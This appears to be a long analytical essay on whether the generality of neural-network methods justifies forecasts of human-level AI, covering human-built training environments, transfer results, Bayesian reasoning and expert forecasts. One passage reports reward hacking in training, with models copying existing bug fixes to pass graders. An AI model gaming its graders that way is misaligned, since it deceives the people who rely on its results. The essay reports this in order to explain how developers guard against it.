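Sutton doubts the current route to human-level AI more than the goal itself. According to IBM's Japanese-language profile (2025), he put the chance of human-level intelligence at 25% within five years and 50% within 15, though he thought it would still take breakthroughs in how AI learns from experience. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years.

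## How much do people still build by hand?

People still do a lot of work for each new domain, though less of it is writing heuristics. To train recent language models, they build practice tasks, write marking schemes and grade answers, and AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on this work. This fits what Brooks argued in his reply to "The Bitter Lesson", that learning moves human effort elsewhere.

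Step 4 of the argument from generality is the inference that the human effort each new domain requires will stop being the limit on AI. This depends on how much of the work people have to repeat for each domain and how much of it AI can take over.

### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

DeepMind described its Go and chess programs as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four things:

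cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in procedures, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, and a would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights. But DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaZero a tree search, the rules of each game, the layout of the board and a convolutional network. Marcus concluded that AlphaZero shows the power of building in the right things. He contrasted it with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which had no built-in rules or tree search, and he doubted that the earlier program could have mastered Go.

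Silver and colleagues report supplying much the same things. AlphaZero receives a position as a stack of grids, each marking one thing, such as where a player's knights are. People designed 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. They also wrote code for the rules, adjusted the amount of random exploration in training to the typical number of legal moves, and set a length at which an unfinished game of chess or shogi became a draw.

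People had built far more into Stockfish, which at the time had hand-written evaluation terms for pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety, a book of openings, and tables of solved endings. AlphaZero used none of these, and some of what it was given was also unnecessary. When the researchers replaced their grid encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, AlphaZero learned slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong.

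The largest items on Marcus's list, the tree search and the type of network, were the same in Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind had tuned the search settings for Go and reused them in the other two games. The network suited Go because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. It suited chess less well, because pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move, but it still worked.

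Marcus was right that AlphaZero wasn't a blank slate. But the argument from generality only requires that people do little work for each new domain, and they did little for chess, shogi and Go.

He also granted that AlphaZero's design may be enough for two-player games without chance or hidden information, but expected other tasks to need different built-in machinery, such as operations on grammatical trees for language. He thought a single design for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either program had. Less than two years later, MuZero played both. It kept the tree search, but its search didn't use the rules of the games. Language models write grammatical English without any built-in grammar. These predictions have mostly failed, although tree search remained useful in games for longer than a strict believer in blank slates would have expected.

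However, board games make it easy to overlook how much work it can take to build an environment for a system to practise in. A programmer can build one for chess in an afternoon or so, but not for designing a presentation or for social work.

### What people supply to a language model

People make some contributions to a language model once for every domain, and repeat others for each domain.

| What people supply | Shared by all domains | Repeated for particular domains |
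|---|---|---|
| Network and training method | the transformer, gradient descent, the training schedule | almost nothing |
| Text for pretraining | filters for spam and duplicates | collections of code, law reports or medical papers |
| Examples to copy | ordinary conversations and instructions | worked solutions by specialists |
| Ratings of answers | a reward model, which is a network that predicts people's ratings | ratings that only specialists can give |
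| Practice by reinforcement learning | software that runs attempts and updates the weights | practice environments, tasks and marking schemes |
| Tools for the finished system | a web browser, a command line | links to a firm's software, instructions about its procedures |

The first row is the reason neural networks can be called a general method. Most of the repeated work is now in the fifth row.

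A reinforcement-learning environment is software in which a model can practise. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website, with realistic listings and prices. A task adds an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and a grader, which is code that scores the result. One copy of a website or a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. For programming, developers often buy a company's old code, including its bugs and the engineers' fixes. The model gets the buggy code, and the grader runs tests to check the model's fix.

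Other domains need more judgement. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a company that wants its model to make better slides may order a copy of PowerPoint and a marking scheme written by management consultants and professional designers. The model then makes thousands of slide decks and learns from the scores.

El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how specialised this work can be. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, spends about 20 hours a week on a project for Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI. Her team writes tasks about fictional cases. In one, the model receives interview notes from a pupil and the parents, school records and a medical report, and has to write the child's social history. A second team reviews the model's answers. Kozak's team has 40 members and the whole project has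 hundreds, all working only on social work.

### What the work costs

The interviews by Barber and Denain and a few published estimates give a rough idea of the prices.

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Computing power used to train on one task | about $2,400 |

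The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. Those attempts cost $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks and wants customers to buy expensive ones, so the estimate may be high. If it is roughly right, the computing power used to train on a typical task costs more than the task itself.

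SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train one product, ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, a small sum for OpenAI.

The experts cost much more in total. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news site, and cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $400 million in those six months. A company quoted in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says its experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 5,000 people working full time. An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data firm, valued this line of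 business at $17 billion or more, according to Gold (2026) in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*.

Developers still spend far more on computing power than on environments. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, evenly over the year, it spent about a twelfth as much on them as on computing in those six months.

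Developers also don't have to repeat all of this work for each new model. Vendors often sell the same environment to several companies, and charge four or five times as much for exclusive use. Forbes reported that Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that this figure covers data services in general and that there is no separate figure for environments.

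Money may be the wrong measure of whether human effort is still a limit. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the main difficulty was making more tasks without letting the quality fall. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said this was the only thing keeping their company from earning more. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have reason to stress how hard environments are to make. But if the interviewees are right, human effort is still one of the limits on AI, and step 4 is not yet true.

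### Why checkable answers matter

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning, explains that automatic graders are appealing because for many tasks a correct solution is hard to demonstrate but easy to check. With a grader, a model can find its own solution by trial and error, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Once the grader exists, another million attempts require only computing time.

Practice can also teach a model more than imitation does. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, started with a small language model that scored 71.6% on a mathematics test. After it learned to imitate 5,000 worked solutions, its score fell to 65.8%. After it practised on 5,000 problems with an automatic grader, its score rose to 79.8%. Imitation might have worked better with different or more solutions, but practice needed only the final answers.

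Tasks with checkable answers still require some human work. Someone has to match the difficulty of the tasks to the model, because a model like DeepSeek-R1 learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 6%, and most of the computation is wasted. Developers therefore want tasks with a range of difficulty, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

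People also have to stop the model from cheating. A model asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the code, in which an engineer has already fixed it, and copy the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this kind of reward hacking as their chief concern about quality, and one said a grader needs "many many iterations" before it is safe from it. Even a model that doesn't cheat can pass the tests with a badly designed program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that automatic checks usually capture only a narrow idea of quality, so subjective tasks still need human feedback.

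In medicine, for example, Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, writes questions for Mercor from both the patient's and the doctor's side, and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts agree on a list of criteria with others in their field and mark answers against it. At some companies a second language model does the marking, so people write the criteria only once for each task. The model being trained can then practise with almost as little human work as in mathematics, as long as the second model applies the criteria well and the first doesn't learn to get high marks for bad answers.

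*RLPR* (2025) tries to do without a grader. The model reasons about a question, and its reward is higher when that reasoning leads it to assign a higher probability to the words of a reference answer. This extends training to questions whose answers can be worded in many ways, but a person still has to write a good reference answer.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, *How Does Claude 4 Think*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that reinforcement learning for language models had been conclusively shown to work only in mathematics and competitive programming. Since then, developers have applied it to office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, where code can often check the result. They started with domains where success is valuable and easy to measure, so their progress is weak evidence about domains where success is hard to measure.

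### Does practice on checkable tasks help elsewhere?

If training on mathematics also made a model a better doctor or social worker, people would not need to build tasks for every profession. Yin and colleagues tested part of this idea by training copies of a small model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on mathematics problems and others on open-ended requests from ordinary conversations. The reward came from either an automatic check of the final answer or a reward model.

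| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The conversation scores are the percentage of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's answer to that of a fixed rival.

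Practice on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the training problems contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but far less than practice on conversation did. Some of that improvement may come from learning to answer requests, which a model trained only to continue text often doesn't do properly. Using more checkable questions didn't close the gap between the two kinds of practice. Another model of the same size had practised on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, and scored 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model that practised on mathematics.

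The transfer in the other direction is more surprising. Training on conversation, without any reference answers, helped with mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. The reward model was trained on a large collection of human preferences, and it may have learned something about correct reasoning from them. People supplied those preferences once, and their work then helped in several domains.

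These results may not hold for the largest models or for long tasks. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming also came within the first 1,000 prompts, which suggests that brief training drew on abilities the model already had from pretraining. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

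Developers' purchases also show that they think training in one subject doesn't fully transfer to others. They wouldn't pay hundreds of people to write social-work tasks if practice on mathematics and programming taught social work equally well. But the purchases don't show how incomplete the transfer is, because the tasks are cheap compared with the computing power, so even a small improvement could justify buying them.

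### AI as a builder

AI already does some of this work. For example, a language model translated AlphaProof's practice problems into Lean. AI also does some of the rating. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write a short list of principles and a language model judges which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic used these judgements instead of human ratings to train a model to avoid harmful answers.

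A model can also invent its own training tasks. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, in which one language model both sets problems and solves them. For example, the model writes a short program and an input, and ordinary software runs the program to find the output. The model then tries to predict that output without running the program. It gets a higher reward for setting problems that it solves only some of the time, so the problems get harder as it improves. On average, the trained model did better at mathematics and programming than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it had already learned from human text, and the method works only where software can supply the answers.

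AI also writes code used to train models. AlphaEvolve, the system that improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, also sped up part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models. That part ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Building environments has been harder to automate. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone has language models write copies of websites, which are often too buggy to be useful. The data company in Sequoia Capital's article says models now help substantially but people remain central. Its experts' hours were still rising quickly, so any time saved per task has so far gone into making more tasks.

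ChinaTalk expects each environment to lose its value as models improve. Eventually, it suggests, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, build a slide-making environment instead of buying one. That would make step 4 true in a way its defenders don't usually describe. Each domain would still need its own tasks and graders, but people would no longer have to make them.

It is easiest to imagine models writing their own graders in domains where they are already good. In social work, for example, a model that can't tell a sound social history from a merely plausible one can't write a reliable grader for it, and a model that practiced with a bad grader would learn the wrong thing. Judging an answer is often easier than producing it, so a model may be able to grade work somewhat better than its own. But the best test of a social work assessment may be how the child is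 doing a year later, and neither an expert nor a model can put that into a grader today.

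## Does a general method justify expecting human-level AI?

Learning that a method is general should barely change a forecast of human-level AI, because methods that later stall can be just as general as methods that succeed. Steady gains across many unrelated domains are much stronger evidence. Neural networks have made such gains, but mostly on tasks where someone can check the results. Forecasters disagree about how far the gains will spread.

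### A Bayesian example

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a forecast. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible learning methods, and 50 of them would lead to human-level AI if people kept developing them. The numbers in this example and the next are invented.

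| Methods | Would reach human level | Would stall | Share that would reach human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Those that run on any kind of data | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Those that improve steadily in many unrelated domains | 40 | 95 | 30% |

All the successful methods run on any data, but so do 90% of the others, so knowing that a method runs on any data multiplies its odds of success by only 1.1. Regression and nearest neighbours are among the 855 methods that run on any data but stall. Steady gains occur in 80% of the successful methods and 10% of the others, so seeing them multiplies the odds by 8.

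The answer also depends on how likely a person thought human-level AI was before considering the evidence. If two forecasters agree that the evidence multiplies the odds by 8, one who started at 1% moves to about 7%, while one who started at 15% moves to 59%.

Multiplying the odds by 8 again for every new success would be a mistake, because the successes may share a cause. Suppose there are three possibilities: a method can reach human level, it can master only work with checkable results, or it works in only a few domains. Gains in games, mathematics and programming might have a probability of 80% under either of the first two possibilities, but 4% under the third.

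| Possibility | At first | After gains in games, mathematics and programming | After many more gains of this kind | After equal gains in work that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches human level | 5% | 15% | 17% | 71% |
| Masters only checkable work | 25% | 75% | 83% | 29% |
| Works in a few domains | 70% | 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The first successes triple the probability of human-level AI, mainly by making the third possibility unlikely. Further successes of the same kind can't raise it above 17%, because they don't distinguish the first possibility from the second. The last column uses a 60% probability of equal gains in hard-to-check work if the method will reach human level, and 5% if it masters only checkable work. If people look for those gains and don't find them, the probability of human-level AI falls from 17% to about 8%.

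### Shah and Gleave in 2019

In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah estimated about a 50% chance of human-level AI within two decades, and a 30–40% chance of reaching it in that time with roughly current techniques. By current techniques he meant deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and gradient descent, perhaps with reinforcement learning, plus a lot of computing power. New ways of combining these would count, as long as the field didn't later see them as a complete change of direction.

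Shah based this on the effects of varied training, not on the fact that neural networks can run on any data. He expected training on a huge variety of tasks to produce the broadly useful concepts that people have, such as objects, causes and three-dimensional space. He also thought such training would resemble evolution, the only process known to have created general intelligence.

Evolution shows that a simple process of trial and selection can produce intelligence without a designer, but also that a general process may rarely do so at the human level. It can adapt almost any organism to almost any environment, yet in about 4 billion years it produced only one species that does mathematics. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that any species able to ask how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did evolve, so our own existence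 is only weak evidence that the process usually succeeds.

The interviewers pointed out that Shah's forecast also depended on computing power growing fast enough. He replied that he didn't have good reasons to believe it would, and that perhaps he should lower his numbers. He thought engineers could be far more efficient than evolution, but acknowledged that others who accepted some of his reasoning expected human-level AI to take a very long time, because evolution had used so much computation.

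Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was more doubtful. In a January 2020 newsletter, Rohin Shah summarises Gleave's interview with AI Impacts and compares Gleave's views with his own. Gleave gave a 10–20% chance that human-level AI would come only from small variations on current techniques, with vastly more data and computing power. Shah gave about 30%. These estimates have no deadline, so they aren't directly comparable with Shah's two-decade forecast.

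Gleave separately gave a 40–50% chance that researchers of the time could, without too much work, understand a doctoral thesis describing the first human-level AI. He therefore thought that a design much like existing ones was possible, but that scaling alone probably wouldn't be enough.

Gleave also said he would raise his estimate if spending more on data and computing produced more milestones. His example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. GPT-3 appeared the next year, and scaling has produced many more such milestones since then. By Gleave's test, a forecaster in 2026 should give current techniques a higher probability than he did.

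Shah's later work is consistent with this view. He is the first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes it as plausible that developers will build extremely capable AI by 2030.

### Hanson's many small steps

Hanson told AI Impacts in September 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He believes intelligence consists of many tools that are each useful for only some tasks. If he is right, people have to find a great many of them.

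His forecast depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances. If human-level AI needs one breakthrough that could come at any time, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance that it comes within 50 years is 22%. If it instead needs 100 separate advances, which arrive at random but on average every two years, the average wait is still 200 years. But the actual wait will nearly always be between 160 and 240 years, and the chance of finishing within 50 is practically zero.

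Hanson thinks the second view is closer to the truth. He notes that even the most-cited papers in every academic field account for a small share of citations, and that the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps. AlphaGo was an unusually large advance, but he considered it no more unusual than earlier advances in 70 years of computing.

He also pointed to earlier waves of excitement about AI, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, people cited demonstrations of things no machine had done before. Neural networks also had impressive demonstrations in 2019, so demonstrations alone couldn't show that this wave was different.

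In surveys at the time, AI researchers often estimated that human-level AI was 40 or 50 years away. Hanson distrusted these estimates because they changed with the question. Estimates of when most people would lose their jobs were about twice as far away as estimates of when computers could do almost everything. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in 20 years. In 2012 he reported that most had said 5–10% of the way to human level, which implies a total of 200 to 400 years at a constant rate.

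The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of this argument. Hanson may be right that intelligence consists of many tools, but people no longer have to find each tool separately. GPT-3 learned to translate, summarise and write code in a single training run, and AlphaEvolve uses language models to search for new algorithms. A method that finds tools could therefore be one of the rare large advances, even if every tool it finds is small. Finding many tools is a more relevant kind of generality than running on any data, but people learned that neural networks could do it only by seeing the results.

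Hanson said that examples of single innovations with large effects on performance could change his view of intelligence, and that he would like people to track the automation of American jobs. He also said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience in AI who thought human-level AI was almost here. Sutton, who has worked in AI for more than 40 years, now gives human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving within five years.

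### Fitting functions and using models

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche raised a different doubt in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), which separates two approaches to AI. One fits a function that turns inputs directly into outputs, as a neural network turns pixels into the word "dog". The other builds a model of how something works and uses that model to reason.

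His example is a balloon that lifts a lever when someone blows air into it. After enough trials, a fitted function can predict the lever's height from the amount of air. But unlike a model of the mechanism, the function can't predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon, because nobody pinched it in the trials.

Darwiche also cites Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, on the difference between a map and a list of turns. Both get a driver to the destination on a normal day, but only the map helps when a road is closed. A list that covered every combination of closures would be impossibly long, because even 50 roads that might be closed have more than a million billion combinations.

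Darwiche's view of generality is consistent with the Bayesian example. Researchers had known for decades that neural networks could represent almost any relationship between inputs and outputs, so their generality couldn't explain their sudden success. He credits more data, faster computers and better ways of fitting functions, along with the discovery that some tasks, such as recognising objects, need only fairly simple functions. He adds that people had lowered their standards. Early researchers compared machine translation with a human translator's work, whereas someone reading a foreign web page is happy with a translation that conveys the gist.

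Darwiche compared the excitement about neural networks with that of the 1980s, when programs built from experts' rules seemed to outperform doctors at some diagnoses. Researchers later found that such programs suited few problems, and funding fell. Darwiche didn't claim the same would happen to neural networks, but he said nobody yet knew which mental abilities could be described by functions simple enough for a network to represent and learn.

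Some of his open questions now have answers. He asked whether any system could pass a science test at the level of a good middle-school pupil, and in 2019 a program called Aristo scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade exam. He also asked whether a function learned purely from data could play Go competitively. In chess, a comparable game, the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained could compete with grandmasters in fast games, though it had learned from a search program's evaluations.

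The distinction has also become less clear. The Sokoban networks learned to plan from rewards alone. A reasoning model can write down that a road is closed, consider another route, and repeat this thousands of times before it answers. Pearl's argument applies to a function that must store every answer in advance, and is much weaker against a network that can work out an answer over many steps.

### Is past success a good guide?

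Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticised step 3 of the argument from generality in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022). They describe a "central dogma" of deep learning that existing networks and training methods can solve a new kind of problem given only new training examples. They accept that deep learning is "quite general compared to previous machine learning methods", but object to extrapolating from the domains where it has worked to very different ones.

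Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between perception, judgement and predicting people's lives. A photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to recognise the cat, but a child's school records leave out most of what will decide the child's future. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for children in more than 4,000 families. They had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family and could use any method. The results appeared in 2020, and the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple regression with four inputs.

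The difficulty of predicting children's lives limits what better methods can achieve, but it isn't much of an obstacle to human-level AI. People can't predict these lives accurately either, and a human-level system only has to match people.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples are more serious for the argument. A team working on car finance struggled even to decide what its program should predict. Products such as self-driving cars also face an endless variety of rare situations, and a single failure can kill someone. Better scores on a test with a fixed list of questions don't show that a system can handle problems like these. Such problems take time to solve, but they aren't permanent barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people were still waiting for self-driving cars, but Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

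Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since focused more on how quickly AI will affect society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because people and organisations adopt technology slowly. Even if they are right, AI could be able to do most intellectual tasks long before firms rely on it for them.

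### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argues that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill, the definition is

intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

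A person who learns a card game in ten minutes and a program that needs ten million games may play equally well. By this definition the person is more intelligent, because the program needed far more experience to reach the same skill. Developers can train a system this way in one domain after another, so even mastery of many domains may be weak evidence of how it will handle the next one.

Chollet designed a test called ARC to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For instance, the second grid in every pair might be the first with its largest shape recoloured red. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting, and each has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

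GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, called this a step-function increase and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models couldn't. o3 had trained on some of the public ARC puzzles, though not on those in the test.

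The next version, ARC-AGI-2, was harder, and models scored only a few per cent when it appeared in March 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games without instructions. Players have to discover the goal and the controls, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. People could solve all the games, while the leading models of the time scored below 1%.

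These results are more direct evidence about generality than high scores in law or medicine, because the test measures how a finished system copes with something unfamiliar. Models do badly on each new kind of puzzle, then improve very quickly once developers work on it. Each version of the test may have led to broader abilities, or developers may only have made models better at one more type of puzzle. The low starting scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that at least part of the improvement was limited to the earlier puzzles. As reasoning models improved, Chollet himself shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI in 2025, from about ten years to five.

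### Longer tasks

The most widely cited measure of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. This length, called the time horizon, was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

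For the update, METR also tested models' judgement, and the results were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

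In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus made related criticisms of an earlier version of METR's graph. He pointed out that it covers software tasks rather than general intelligence, and that an employee who failed half the time would not be reliable. He also attributed much of the recent improvement to conventional tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. If he is right, the graph partly measures what networks can do when combined with older methods, as AlphaProof combined a network with a proof checker.

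Figures from inside AI companies are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents therefore fail about half the time on tasks that would take a person a few hours, not 27 hours. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated the human times and its researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

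In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that real work is much messier than the tests, and that the gap between the two is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. But progress on real work was still fast. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

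All this evidence is about results, mostly in software. It shows that neural networks are improving quickly at one important kind of work, but it isn't enough by itself to show whether the method will reach human level or master only work that can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautions that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

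### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence on this point. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. People judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's, since no program can check an animated advertisement the way Lean checks a proof.

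When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

This is close to the evidence in the last column of the second Bayesian table. One system improved quickly in several unrelated fields, and people judged the results. It falls short because the agent still failed most of the projects. Freelance projects also come with a clear brief and the necessary files, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what the client wants or what has gone wrong. Since developers pay experts to build practice tasks for one profession after another, we can't tell from the index how much of the gain came from such practice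 and how much from broader ability.

### A wave of mathematical proofs

Progress has been most dramatic in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Only about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with about a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

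The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Results that OpenAI published in October are more informative about generality. OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to agents running on one unreleased model, and they solved 372, in fields from geometry and algebra to probability and logic. Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nearly all the solutions came from the same prompt, with an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. Nobody had to write heuristics for each branch of mathematics, whereas Deep Blue's designers had to write them for chess.

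The model is a general system within mathematics. Its success rate was about 9%, which is very high for problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems the agents failed to solve. That data would help mathematicians judge whether the method works equally well in every branch of mathematics.

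But the Bayesian example requires unrelated domains, and algebra and probability both have exact rules, a large written record and proofs that a computer can check. After dozens of successes in mathematics, one more adds little to the case for expecting success in social work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, concludes from the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. If he is right, a method that masters only checkable work could still help researchers find a successor that learns well without checkable answers. Human-level AI would then arrive even if today's neural networks could never have reached it alone.

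### Current forecasts

This possibility is central to the shortest forecasts. Earlier in November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's own contribution to the research.

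A few days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), citing this kind of speed-up as its main evidence. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a higher standard than human-level AI, which only has to match people.

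Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla formula and a founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that AI improving itself would surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. In April 2025, he had told Patel he expected it around 2045 or later. He argued then that AI still lacked several important abilities, and that earlier ones had arrived only with very large increases in computing power. That is close to Hanson's view that progress takes many steps, but Erdil expects the remaining ones to take decades rather than centuries.

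None of these forecasters relies on neural networks' ability to run on any data. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on the measured speed of AI research, and Erdil on what further progress has needed in the past. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence about results in one field, and AI research is only partly checkable. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, but nobody can immediately score the choice of what to study next. METR's models failed at something similar when they had to design useful tests. If models soon become good at such choices, that would strongly support the shorter forecasts.
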